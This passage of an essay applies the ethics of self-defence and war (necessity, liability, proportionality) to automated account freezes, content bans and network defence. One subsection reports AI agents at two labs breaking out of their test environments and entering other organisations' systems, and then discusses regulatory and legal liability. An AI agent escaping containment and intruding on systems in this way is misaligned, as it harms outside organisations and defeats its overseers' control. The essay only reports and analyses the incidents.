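| Close the account | [60, 75] | 55 more done, 5 more averted | Fails |

Closing the account is proportionate, since it averts 75 units of harm and causes 60. But it fails the necessity test because the bank could place a hold instead, and closure would have to avert 125 units to be justified over a hold. Closure also fails when compared with the query, because it causes 59 more units of harm and averts only 35 more.

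If closure were the bank's only tool, though, it would pass Lazar's test, which covers only the options a defender really has. A bank could then make closure "necessary" by never building a way to hold a payment. The duty of precaution prevents this because it covers the choice of tools.

Both the query and the hold pass, so on Lazar's view the bank may choose either. Thomas Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, gives a stricter test for war, which subtracts each option's harms from its benefits and permits only the option with the best balance. Here the balances are 39 for the query, 65 for the hold and 15 for closure, so only the hold is allowed. Lazar's view seems right when defenders are risking their own losses. It is more doubtful for a bank, because the fraud's victims would bear the losses from its leniency, so Hurka's test looks better in that case.

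Hurka also limits which benefits count. A boost to the economy cannot make a war proportionate. By the same reasoning, a bank cannot add to its 75 the good publicity from announcing how many accounts it has closed.

If the bank may presume necessity, as soldiers may against a legitimate target, closing the account meets the requirement without the bank having to consider whether a hold would be enough.

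Setting the payee's own losses to zero has the same effect. Suppose that 58 of the 60 units of harm from closure fall on him and 2 on his flatmate, while the query and the hold affect only him. The query, the hold and closure then become [0, 40], [0, 70] and [2, 75]. Closure now does 2 more units of harm than the hold and averts 5 more, so it passes. The only change is that the bank now treats him as a legitimate target, though it doesn't yet know that he is one.

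The law of war has a necessity rule for civilians. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, an attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. Lazar objects to the word "similar". He imagines twenty elite fighters hiding in an apartment block with fifty civilians. Artillery would probably kill the fighters and many of the civilians, while snipers would put no civilians at risk but let a few fighters escape. Since the advantages are not similar, the rule allows the artillery, provided the attack is proportionate. The threshold rules for self-defence have the same fault. Lazar would rewrite the provision so that commanders have to weigh military advantage against the risk to civilians.

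### The sleeping fighter

Experts disagree about whether soldiers may always presume necessity. Those at the Red Cross meeting in Geneva split over the rebel asleep at home with his family in government territory. Gaggioli records that a narrow majority thought soldiers could lawfully attack him. They argued that the law of war, as the specialised law for armed conflict, takes precedence over human rights law and lets soldiers attack fighters at any time. They also argued that if soldiers had to wait until a fighter posed an imminent threat, he would in effect have a civilian's protection.

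The minority would have required an arrest where possible. The man was a fighter, but he was alone, asleep and in an area the government held, so the situation seemed to them more like police work. They would have decided differently if he had been asleep in a rebel camp. Others doubted that control of an area is a workable test, because an army may control the house but not the village around it, and the man's comrades may come to his rescue.

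People who accept the war model here still disagree about capture. The ICRC holds that soldiers may kill a legitimate target at any time, unless it is clear that they can capture him without additional risk to themselves. Some of the experts agreed that necessity and humanity impose such a legal limit. Others replied that these principles underlie the law of war but add no rules to it. In practice the two groups differed less, because most of those who would have allowed the attack expected a reasonable commander to order a capture anyway. Prisoners can provide intelligence, and an army that kills people at home loses local support.

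The ICRC's exception is modest, as Lazar's pairs show. A capture that adds no risk protects the soldiers just as well as a killing and does much less harm, like [10, 10] against [11, 10]. The policing model also covers cases like [15, 14], in which going easier on the suspect leaves the enforcer somewhat worse off. If a hold stopped exactly as much fraud as closing the account, even the ICRC's version of the war model would rule out closure. In the payment case, closure averts five more units, so that version would let the bank close the account.

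Lazar argues that the necessity standard is more permissive for soldiers than for people defending themselves in private life. Necessity is harder to satisfy in war because soldiers know less than someone fighting off a mugger about whether the threat is unjustified and whether the people they shoot are liable, and because killing one enemy soldier rarely affects the outcome. If the same standard governed war and self-defence, either hardly any killing in war would be justified or private self-defence would become far too easy to justify. Lazar concludes that war has its own standard and that reductive individualism is therefore false.

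A reductive individualist could instead accept that far fewer killings in war are justified than most people think. Either way, the argument gives banks little support. It relies on a strong conviction that some wars are worth fighting, and nobody is as strongly convinced that banks must be free to close accounts on thin evidence. Without such a conviction, uncertainty about the payee is a reason to prefer the hold.

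### Attacks that move too fast

One expert in Geneva argued that rules on targeting must be simple because soldiers make split-second decisions. Network defenders can support the same argument with figures. Intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first system they broke into to others, and the fastest took 27 seconds, according to Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* (2026). Criminals who break in often hand over access to a second group, which might then deploy ransomware. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median time before that hand-over at 22 seconds in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*, an executive at ReliaQuest, which sells automated defence, says defenders using AI contain an attack in four minutes on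 average, against 16 hours without automation.

Even if the vendor's comparison is flattering, these figures strongly support letting software act without waiting for a person. They only weakly support harsh measures, because software can apply mild ones just as quickly. Microsoft says its Defender security software can automatically stop a hijacked user account from reaching protected machines without disabling the account. It can also cut off a suspicious device, isolate a device for a limited time, or suspend the account altogether. On critical machines it uses narrower blocks so that people can keep working, and the customer's security staff can undo any of these actions.

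Speed rules out trying measures one after another to see whether each fails. If an intruder needs only 27 seconds, a defender who spends five minutes testing a gentle block will be too late. But neither Lazar's test nor the UN's principles for police require a defender to try steps that are unlikely to work. Engineers can compare the options before any attack, so the system can go straight to the mildest measure likely to be enough.

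British rules in force since 30 October 2024 let the payer's bank delay a transfer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The bank can do this only if it needs more time for its enquiries, and only for as long as necessary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). Guidance from the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, gives the maximum as four business days. These rules cover the bank sending the money, so they wouldn't authorise the freeze in the payment case, but they are an example of a legislature choosing a short, conditional hold for a fast-moving crime.

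A better objection to mild measures is that some of them warn the attacker or leave him a way back in. IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), a joint advisory by American and allied agencies, concerns intruders who keep several hidden routes into a network. Some of them break into mail servers or administrators' accounts to see whether they have been detected. Closing one route may alert them and spoil the chance of removing them completely, and they may also act to secure their access to other networks. The advisory therefore suggests establishing the full extent of their access, where possible, and then removing them everywhere at once. The NSA, one of the agencies behind it, likewise advises fully understanding the intruders' access before responding visibly.

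In Lazar's terms, a measure that tips off the attacker averts less harm. Suppose a warning would let a fraud ring rescue most of its money, so that the query does 1 unit of harm and averts only 10, while the hold does 5 and averts only 15. Closing the account, which still does 60 and averts 75, would now pass the necessity test. It does 55 more units of harm than the hold but averts 60 more, and it does 59 more than the query but averts 65 more.

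But a ring that abandons an account after a query will probably abandon it after a closure too, so the 75 should also fall. The risk of a tip-off favours a harsher measure only if that measure catches what the milder one would miss, as shutting every route at once does. The tip-off argument is also hard to reconcile with the argument from speed, because the agencies want defenders to leave the intruders alone for a while and investigate. And the agencies recommend these measures for the defenders' own networks, so their advice doesn't support disabling a stranger's router.

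### Milder measures that someone else could take

In the router case, the service under attack may run out of mild options while the household's internet provider could still filter the traffic near its source or ask the family to restart and update the router. *Necessity and Other-Defence* argues that options available to someone else also count. In its main example, a careful driver loses control of his car through a freak accident, and a pedestrian can save himself only by destroying the car with a grenade, which would kill the driver. Another person can, and will, raise spikes that burst the tyres and leave the driver with minor injuries. Killing him is then unnecessary, although the pedestrian has no milder option himself. Defence is meant to stop the threat, not to punish the driver, so he should suffer as little as possible, whoever acts.

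If the pedestrian cannot know that help is coming, he may act on the evidence he has. Lazar is stricter about people who are already acting together. He imagines three people under attack. Acting alone, each can save himself only by killing his attacker, but together they could subdue all three attackers. If they form a group and still kill, the group has acted wrongly, even if each of them reasonably believed he had no alternative.

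A service and an internet provider that have a standing arrangement for handling floods of traffic are fairly close to such a group. Without that arrangement, disabling the family's router could be necessary only if the service had good reason to think the provider would not act in time, and a service that has never contacted the provider will rarely have such a reason.

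## Liability: who may be acted against

In the payment example, whether the bank could close the payee's account depended on how much it discounted his losses, which depends on whether he is liable. A knowing accomplice is liable to lose the stolen money, but an honest seller is not. The dupe is harder to classify because he is a money mule, someone who passes stolen money through his own account, but doesn't know it.

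### Liability, desert and punishment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two justifications for harming someone. Under a lesser-evil justification, the person keeps a right against the harm, so the good achieved must be much greater than the harm. The standard example is an engineer who diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and kills one workman on a side track. The workman has done nothing to lose his right, and many people think such victims should receive compensation. Under a liability justification, the person has no right against the harm in the circumstances. If a jealous man tries to kill his rival and the rival wounds him in self-defence, the attacker has no complaint or claim to compensation and may not fight back.

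In the router case, if the family are liable, a service that disables their router owes them nothing. If they aren't, the service needs a much stronger reason, such as keeping a hospital running, and it owes them a working connection afterwards.

Liability also differs from desert. If a person deserves to suffer, it is because of what he did, whether or not his suffering helps anyone. Liability to defensive harm depends on what the harm would prevent. A fraudster who gave up crime a year ago may deserve punishment, but freezing his account today protects nobody. Punishment also normally waits until a court or some other body has established guilt, but a defender can't wait that long during an attack.

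Platforms often mix defence with punishment. Removing a post that reveals someone's address is defensive. Banning its author for life is defensive only to the extent that it prevents more such posts. If the platform bans her mainly because she deserves it, the ban is a punishment.

Even a guilty attacker may not be liable to every harm that would stop him. Suppose a gunman chases his victim to a cliff edge, and the victim has both a gun and a parachute. Internalists such as McMahan think a person can be liable only to necessary harm. On their view, shooting the gunman would wrong him because the victim could jump safely, much as Killoren thinks the boxer wrongs the scrawny philosopher. But then the gunman seems entitled to defend himself against the shot, which is a difficulty for internalists. Externalists think the gunman's conduct determines what he is liable to, so an unnecessary shot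 would be wrong but would not wrong him.

The philosophers Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong take a middle position, arguing that even a culpable attacker keeps a humanitarian right not to be seriously harmed when others could easily avoid harming him. This would explain why a bank may wrong even a knowing accomplice by locking him out of his wages when holding one transfer would have been enough.

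### What makes someone liable

Philosophers give four main accounts of what makes a person liable. All four concern unjust threats, meaning threats of harm to people who are not liable to it.

Kimberly Ferzan's culpability account makes a person liable only if they are blameworthy for the threat or otherwise open to moral criticism for it. A jealous attacker is liable, but a careful driver whose car goes out of control is not. If the wind blows a woman down a well, she is not liable either, even if her fall will kill a man trapped at the bottom unless he vaporises her with a ray gun. Many people find this account too strict because they think the man in the well and a pedestrian in the car's path may still defend themselves.

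Judith Jarvis Thomson's causal account lets a man defend himself against a woman who will kill him by falling on him, even though she can't help it. Thomson reasons that the woman has no right to kill him, so she has a duty not to. If she lands on him, she will fail in that duty and violate his right, so she has no right against his defence. Critics reply that a falling stone has no right to kill either, yet stones don't violate rights. Thomson's defenders can limit the account to moral agents, but it has another problem. A man who maliciously blocks someone's escape from a fire is plausibly liable. If only his causal role matters, a man who blocks the way innocently must be liable too, which Thomson denies.

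McMahan's responsibility account falls between these two. A person is liable if she is morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if she is not to blame for it. Michael Otsuka, who holds a similar view, requires that she be of sound mind, control her actions and know that what she is doing is dangerous. The falling woman does not meet these conditions. McMahan thinks the driver is responsible, because she chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk. She put other people at risk, so if someone must be harmed as a result, it is fairer that it be her than the pedestrian.

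Critics think this view rests too much on small differences in risk. McMahan says a man is not liable if a terrorist has secretly wired his phone so that his next call will set off a bomb, because the man had no reason to suspect it. But rigged phones and freak car accidents are both possible, and they differ only in how unlikely they are. Lazar objects that a risky choice followed by very bad luck is not enough to make someone lose their right to life. The pedestrian also took a risk by walking beside a road, so tossing a coin might be fairer.

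On Quong's moral status account, a person's liability depends on what she assumed about other people's rights. In one of McMahan's cases, a homeowner has seen on the news that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell, and she aims a shotgun at him. Shooting is permissible on her evidence only because that evidence suggests he has lost his right to life. He still has that right, and Quong thinks treating him as if he lacked it makes her liable. A careful driver makes no such assumption. Careful driving is a justified practice even though it sometimes kills people, so in Quong's view she keeps her usual rights. David Clark objects that mistakes about whether an act is dangerous can also make people liable.

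### The mule, the household and the sharer

These accounts grew out of cases about killing, so applying them to software takes some extrapolation. As well as the mule and the household, the table covers a user who shares a false story in good faith.

| Account | Deceived mule | Household with the hijacked router | User who shares a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** (Ferzan) | Not liable unless he ignored clear warning signs | Not liable | Not liable unless she was careless |
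| **Causal** (Thomson) | Liable | Doubtful, since the family do nothing | Liable if the story will violate someone's rights |
| **Responsibility** (McMahan) | Probably liable | Probably not liable | Liable if she could foresee that it might be false and harmful |
| **Moral status** (Quong) | Probably liable | Not liable | Liable if the story falsely accuses someone |

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls people like the mule "minimally responsible" threateners, meaning that they bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat but not enough to be culpable. They include people who act under duress, make a reasonable mistake about a risky activity, or have a cognitive impairment that makes it extremely hard to see what they are doing wrong. Mules can fit any of these descriptions, since a recruiter may threaten a debtor, offer a fake job or pick someone with dementia.

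A job that consists of receiving strangers' money and passing it on should make most people a little suspicious, so the dupe is probably liable on McMahan's view. He is probably liable on Quong's too, because he may move the money only if nobody else has a claim to it, and the fraud victim has one. Lazar's objection has less force when the stakes are this low. Bad luck may be too slight a basis for losing one's life, but it seems enough to justify making a person wait a day while the bank asks questions, though much less clearly enough to justify closing his account.

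How much the bank may do could also depend on how culpable the mule is. Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression*, describes the most permissive plausible view of killing in self-defence. A defender may kill an innocent threatener only to protect vital interests such as life, but may perhaps kill a culpable one to protect lesser interests, because a threatener's interests count for less the more culpable she is. Lazar counts keeping a particular sum of money as a lesser interest. Applied to harms less serious than killing, this view would let a bank do more to an accomplice than to a dupe to save the same £2,000.

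Quong rejects this sliding scale. He imagines two people about to commit the same violent mugging, one of them under mild pressure from others, and thinks their victims may use the same amount of force. He thinks the limit on force depends on how important the threatened right is. If he is correct, a bank need not find out how guilty a mule is before deciding how much it may do, which would suit software that can't judge guilt. The bank would still need to know that the payee isn't an honest seller.

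The family are like the man with the rigged phone, since they had no reason to suspect their router. But criminals hijack routers far more often than they rig phones, so the family's case is somewhere between his and the driver's. McMahan's account therefore doesn't clearly settle whether they are liable. Thomson's is also hard to apply, because the family are not falling towards anyone and a router, like a stone, can't violate a right.

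Victor Tadros's broader idea of liability works better here. He thinks people are liable to burdens that they have a duty to bear, even if they have forfeited nothing. Taxpayers are liable in this way. A family who learned that their router was helping to knock a hospital offline would have a duty to unplug it for a while, because doing so would be a minor inconvenience. So they seem to be liable to a short disconnection even before they learn of the attack. They have no duty to give up a working router for good, so this argument doesn't justify permanently disabling it.

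If their internet provider warns them and they do nothing, they may become liable to more harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sally, who could easily pull a drowning man out of a river but doesn't want to wet her shoes. Some writers think that because she refuses this easy rescue, she becomes liable to greater harm, even the loss of a finger, if that is the only way he can save himself. Others limit her liability to the harm she should have accepted at the start.

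A defender might instead claim a personal permission to put his own life, or his family's, ahead of other people's. Quong uses this permission to explain why the man in the well may fire even though the falling woman is not liable. The permission is mutual, so she could fire back. It gives little support to a company protecting its revenue, and it might entitle the household to resist the company's intrusion.

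Many false stories threaten nobody's rights, and none of the four accounts makes a person liable for sharing them. A rumour that a named shopkeeper abducts children is different, because people may attack him. Someone who shares the rumour because she believes it resembles the homeowner with the shotgun, since she assumes that the shopkeeper has lost his right against the accusation through something he did. Sharing a false claim that a herb cures meningitis may be just as dangerous, but it involves a mistake about medicine rather than about anyone's rights. Quong's account would therefore excuse the person who shares the herb claim but not the person who shares the rumour. That seems arbitrary, which supports Clark's objection.

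Joseph Bowen and James Goodrich drop the requirement that a threat must wrong someone, and require only that the act be impermissible, all things considered. Their standard might cover a lie that damages an election without wronging any particular voter. It would also let platforms treat users as liable in many more cases, which a platform rarely needs to do when it can remove the post.

The homeowner also resembles a bank that mistakes an honest seller for an accomplice. The bank's evidence may make the freeze permissible, but the freeze harms someone who has lost no rights. By McMahan's reasoning, the bank took a risk by acting on a score, so it is fairer for the bank to bear the loss than the seller. Quong's account also counts against the bank, because it treated the seller as if he lacked a right that he had. Both views support compensating people for mistaken freezes, even when the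 bank was careful.

### Acting on status

All four accounts make liability depend on an individual's own conduct or causal role, whereas status-based targeting requires only membership of a group. Two American examples from Loehr's *Lethal Force at Home and Abroad* illustrate the contrast. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a police officer had shot a "young, slight, and unarmed" burglar as he climbed a fence. The Supreme Court held that police may shoot a fleeing felon only if this is necessary to prevent his escape and they have good reason to think he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury, so being a felon was not enough. By contrast, the government memo that approved the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom a CIA drone struck in Yemen in 2011, relied partly on his membership of an enemy force, but also on his continuous planning of attacks.

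However, as Loehr points out, the Court in *Garner* let officers infer danger from a violent crime the suspect had already committed. Enforcers can then treat past conduct much like a status. An account with several old strikes may face harsher treatment for a borderline post, even though the strikes are not evidence of what the new post means.

Even the traditional view of war bases a soldier's status on something he does. According to Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, its supporters hold that by engaging in military acts, combatants give up their right not to be killed.

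Enforcement systems already act against people because of their status. Banks freeze the assets of anyone on a government sanctions list. Platforms close accounts that represent organisations they have banned, whatever those accounts have posted. Many also close accounts that share a device, phone number or payment card with a banned one. This catches a fraudster who returns under a new name, but it can also catch his sister who once borrowed his laptop. Network operators block whole ranges of internet addresses, or all traffic from a country. Even blocking a single address can cut off people uninvolved in an attack, since many homes or phones may share it.

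Blocking traffic from a country need not imply that anyone there is liable. A shop in Leeds that delivers only in Yorkshire can block all traffic from Brazil without wronging Brazilians, who have no right to browse its website. The same block on a consulate's visa website could wrong them, because people there depend on the site and may have a claim to use it. Closing a linked bank account is more serious still if it holds someone's savings. The bank then needs a reason that applies to that person. A shared laptop may justify asking her some questions, but it does not justify taking away her money.

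### Membership and guilt by association

The best argument for acting against people because of their membership is that joining a criminal group is itself an act. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Saba Bazargan, Bob serves as the lookout for a bank robbery. He falls asleep at once, and the gang would have gone ahead without him. The others then threaten to kill a witness, and a passer-by can save her only by shooting Bob, which would make them flee. Most people think Bob is a legitimate target, although he has contributed nothing to the threat.

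Bazargan explains this by Bob's intention to do his part in the robbery. The argument runs as follows.

1. The gang's members take part in a joint project, and each intends to play a role in it.
2. That shared intention connects each member morally to threats that the others pose in carrying out the project.
3. A member can therefore be liable to harm that stops such a threat, even if his own part made no difference.

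A fraud ring often has members who resemble the sleeping lookout. One might open a spare account in case the bank freezes the main one, and never use it. If he knows what the account is for, the argument supports freezing it before any stolen money arrives.

A related argument concerns members who contribute only slightly. In one example, a man who wants to drown someone in a bathtub pays 110 helpers to pour in a litre of water each, when 100 litres would be enough. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems the victim may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. McMahan and Fabre, however, think most civilians contribute too little to an unjust war to be liable to attack. A freeze harms a fraud ring's members far less than death would, so a small contribution may be enough to justify it.

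The standard objection is guilt by association. People share relatives, flatmates and customers with criminals, attend the same mosques or support the same causes, without joining in any crime. Bazargan's argument does not support acting against them, because they do not share the criminals' intention. The deceived mule doesn't share it either, since he intends to help an employer process payments. Any liability he has must therefore come from the risk he took, not from belonging to the ring.

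The argument also has limits for actual members. Some armed groups run clinics as well as militias, and a nurse may intend to do her part in treating patients without intending any part in an attack. A platform that bans everyone connected with the organisation treats the clinic and the militia as one project. It may still have good reason to close the group's official account, which represents the whole organisation, while leaving the nurse's personal account open.

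Software mostly detects links, such as shared devices and frequent transfers, while the argument for liability depends on intentions. A link can help show that someone knowingly joined a ring, especially if several independent signs agree. But a bank that closes an account because of a link alone has not established the intention that would make the account holder liable.

### Tracing attacks through innocent machines

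*The Ethics of Tracing Hacker Attacks through the Machines of Innocent Persons* (Himma, 2004) considers whether the victim of an attack may enter hijacked machines to trace the attack to its source. Himma calls this an invasive traceback. It is milder than disabling a router and need not damage anything, but it still trespasses on the property of someone who has done nothing wrong.

Himma first tests the traceback against what he calls the Defense Principle. A person may use force against an attack if the force is proportional, is necessary to repel the attack or prevent its harm, and falls only on those responsible. Himma allows an exception for innocent attackers, such as someone who is not responsible for his actions because he is insane, and hijacked machines seem to fit this exception. The principle still cannot justify a traceback, because a traceback does nothing to stop the attack.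 It works only while the attack continues, so the person tracing the attack has a reason to let it go on.

Himma's description of the exception for innocent attackers as "nearly unquestioned" is too strong, because McMahan and Otsuka both question it. Otsuka argues that a person with no responsibility for a threat has the same moral status as a bystander. If he is right, the household keeps the same protection as a bystander even though its router is taking part in the attack.

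Himma then discusses his Necessity Principle, which is a lesser-evil justification and not the necessity requirement that Lazar analyses. In Himma's example, an attacker stands in an absent neighbour's garden and throws petrol bombs at a house with a child inside. The child's mother may enter the garden to stop him. Infringing a right in this way is permissible if it will probably achieve something of great moral value, that value is significantly greater than what the right protects, there is no other way to achieve it, and the person acting otherwise respects the owner's rights. That person must also have adequate reason to believe that these conditions hold.

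Tracebacks meet most of these conditions. Bringing a criminal to justice matters more than avoiding a simple digital trespass, and police usually respond too slowly to trace an attack while it is under way. But a traceback is unlikely to succeed, because a competent attacker works through several layers of other people's machines, and each layer makes him much harder to find. Himma concludes that a private victim may ordinarily use a traceback only if she has evidence that the attack comes directly from the attacker's own machine. Victims would then almost never be permitted to enter innocent people's machines, since a direct attack doesn't pass through any.

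Himma limits his conclusion to private parties and the technology of 2004. If newer tools can reliably trace an attack through many machines, the condition that failed then may now be met. Better tools would not remove his further worry that companies that find one another inside their networks may stop trusting each other, and that an intrusion into a foreign government's machines could raise tensions between states. A victim in the middle of an attack can hardly estimate how likely either outcome is.

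Disabling the household's router would stop part of the attack, so it avoids Himma's main reason for rejecting tracebacks under the Defense Principle. But it also does more harm than a traceback. *Targeting the innocent* (Himma, 2004), a companion paper on aggressive countermeasures, argues that victims usually cannot predict the consequences well enough to know that the good will significantly outweigh the harm to innocent people. The service under attack does not know, for instance, whether an elderly relative's emergency alarm depends on the same router.

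### When the attacker is an AI agent

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and got into other organisations' systems. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. Legal experts question whether the EU's AI Act, which exempts research, covers the incidents, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

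The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the Act. Such a fine would not settle who, if anyone, was liable to defensive harm while the agents were inside the other systems.

Suppose nobody told the agent to attack. The agent may control its actions and have information about their dangers, which might satisfy a version of Otsuka's conditions, but whether an AI system can be morally responsible or have rights is unsettled. A defender need not resolve this before cutting the agent's connection. Disconnecting an agent that has no rights does not wrong it, and if the agent does have rights, losing a connection is a small harm to impose on an attacker. The harder question concerns the people a stronger response would harm.

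The company that ran the test is the most obvious party to hold liable. On McMahan's account, it knowingly took a risk with other people's systems, so it should bear the loss when the test goes wrong. On Ferzan's account, it is liable only if it was at fault, for example because it contained the agent carelessly. On Quong's account, a careful company might not be liable at all, if testing agents with good precautions is a justified practice like careful driving. McMahan's answer seems best here. The company chose to run the test and hoped to gain from it, while the organisations whose systems the agent entered had no say. The loss is also modest, since the company may lose an experiment or have to pay for repairs. Its liability would not extend to a counter-attack that took down services its customers rely on, because those customers are bystanders.

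Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that an advocacy group has sued OpenAI, arguing that the company is responsible for its agents' conduct. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Under this law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Removing this defense does not prove that the company broke any rule, but the law fits McMahan's view that the person who takes a risk should not make others bear its consequences.

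In that case one company both built the agent and ran it. With a freely downloadable model, the developer and the operator are usually different people. Some philosophers set stricter conditions for liability for enabling a threat than for posing it directly. This would make the operator, who gave the agent its tools and set it running, a more justifiable target than the developer. If the operator has disappeared and the agent is running on hijacked routers, the people the defender can reach are mostly households that know nothing about it. For any harm to them beyond a short disconnection, the defender would need a lesser-evil justification and would owe them compensation that it might never recover from anyone else.

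## Proportionality: weighing harm to targets and bystanders

A defender who promises to compensate a household must still keep the harm proportionate. The limit depends on whether the people harmed are liable, so Jeff McMahan divides proportionality into two requirements. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm a defender may do to people who are liable to some defensive harm, and wide proportionality limits how much a defender may do to people who are not.

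### Narrow and wide proportionality

Suppose a shopkeeper can stop a pickpocket only by breaking his neck. The pickpocket is liable to a shove but not to death, so killing him is disproportionate in the narrow sense, even if nobody else is nearby. Now suppose a shove would stop him but also knock a baby's pram down a flight of stairs. The harm to the pickpocket is acceptable, but the harm to the baby is disproportionate in the wide sense.

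The wide limit, which covers harm to people who are not liable, is much stricter and requires a lesser-evil justification. A woman may kill two men who are trying to murder her if nothing less will save her, but she may not kill two bystanders to save herself. Both limits can apply to the same person. If a deceived money mule is liable to a one-day hold on his money and the bank keeps it for a month, the bank needs a lesser-evil justification for the other 29 days, to which he is not liable.

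The law of war contains only the wide limit, on harm to bystanders. It prohibits attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", in the words of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Enemy soldiers' deaths hardly count, and Thomas Hurka notes in *Proportionality and Necessity* that on standard military views, killing a thousand enemy soldiers to save one of your own is not disproportionate. Police must respect both limits, and should avoid harming bystanders as far as possible, even if that means a suspect gets away.

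Bystanders in war are usually people near the target, but in automated enforcement the bystander is often the target himself, because the software has flagged the wrong person. The war model counts harm to bystanders but not to targets, so a bank that follows it and treats everyone it flags as a fraudster will ignore the losses of an honest seller flagged by mistake. To apply even the war model properly, the bank must estimate how many flagged customers are innocent and count their losses in full.

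### Which benefits count

The bank also has to decide which benefits to weigh against those losses. Hurka distinguishes two kinds of just cause for war. An independent just cause, such as resisting an invasion, can justify a war by itself. A conditional just cause, such as disarming an aggressor, deterring future aggressors or ending lesser humanitarian wrongs, counts as a benefit only once an independent cause exists. When Argentina invaded the Falklands in 1982, the islands had so few inhabitants that recovering them may not have justified a war. Deterring other invasions may have done more to make Britain's response proportionate.

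The Oversight Board relied partly on deterrence when it upheld the ban of the user who had put a bullseye over a journalist's face. It wanted Meta to communicate a "robust and deterrent position" on threats of violence. On Hurka's account, deterrence counts as a benefit here because the threats already justified acting against the user. Hurka requires this independent cause to be serious, since otherwise any trivial wrong would let deterrence justify a war. By the same reasoning, Meta could not ban someone for a mild insult just to deter other users.

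He also suggests that some benefits count only if they result from achieving the just cause. If Saddam Hussein had seized Saudi Arabia's oil as well as Kuwait's and driven up the world price, preventing the economic damage would have counted in favour of fighting him. But if military spending ended a recession, that benefit would not count, because it would come from the means of fighting. Similarly, a bank may count customers' greater confidence in online payments if it results from less fraud, but not the wages it saves by closing accounts without reviewing them.

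Hurka excludes far fewer harms than benefits when judging proportionality. Damage to the economy, for example, counts against a war. A platform must therefore count the sales a shop loses because of a ban, but not the advertising revenue the platform gains from it. Hurka does exclude the sadness an aggressor's citizens feel at their country's defeat. A harasser's frustration at losing access to his victim seems equally irrelevant.

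### Harm without physical injury

More than 500 people contacted the BBC in 2025 about accounts they said Meta had wrongly banned, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Yassmine Boussihmed, who had spent five years building an Instagram profile for her dress shop in Eindhoven, lost over 5,000 followers and some clients. Duncan Edmonstone, who has stage four lung cancer, lost access to his Facebook support groups for 12 days. He said advice from group members had changed other patients' treatment, so his ban may also have harmed people who never dealt with Meta's enforcement system.

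A former teacher whom the BBC calls Ryan lost his Instagram account in May over an accusation of child sexual exploitation. Meta restored it at the end of July and apologised, but banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case. He feared that the police would come to his door. Restoring an account returns the photos and followers but doesn't undo two months of living under that accusation. A suspension for spam might last just as long and do much less harm, so a platform that measures only lost access will underestimate the harm of some mistakes.

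In February 2026, *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, 2026) described four more such cases, including a mother who could no longer reach her daughter's diabetes support group. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported that Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, had lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office has confirmed a rise in complaints about lockouts, according to Boston 25 News' *Back in Business*.

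None of these reports shows how often Meta makes such mistakes. According to BBC's *'There is a problem'*, Meta acknowledged that a "technical error" had wrongly suspended some Facebook Groups but denied a wider problem. Enforcement may also have very large benefits. Meta said in July 2025 that it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. If most of those removals were correct, they may have protected many children from serious harm, and a fair assessment has to include that as well as what happened to Ryan.

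Meta also began to impose its harshest penalty for less direct conduct. Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, found that Meta's new guidelines allowed it to disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content, while the previous version mentioned only restricting some features. Someone who deliberately saves such material may well be liable to lose the account, but someone who accidentally taps "like" while scrolling is not, so a ban for one tap could be disproportionate in the narrow sense.

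Removing a post harms its audience as well as its author, and this harm can be serious when the post is footage of war. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser, 2020) cites press reports in which activists and journalists in the Middle East said Facebook's AI had removed their accounts because it misclassified their content as terrorist promotion. Facebook acknowledged that such decisions needed a human reviewer with "regional and language expertise".

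Such a removal may most harm victims and their families, who need the footage as evidence. In 2017, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, based partly on execution videos that had circulated on social media. If a platform deletes the only surviving copy of such a video, no appeal can bring it back. Leaving execution videos up can also help an armed group recruit. But a platform can prevent most of that harm by hiding a video from the public and keeping a copy for investigators, which makes permanent deletion hard to justify.

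### Thailand's account freezes

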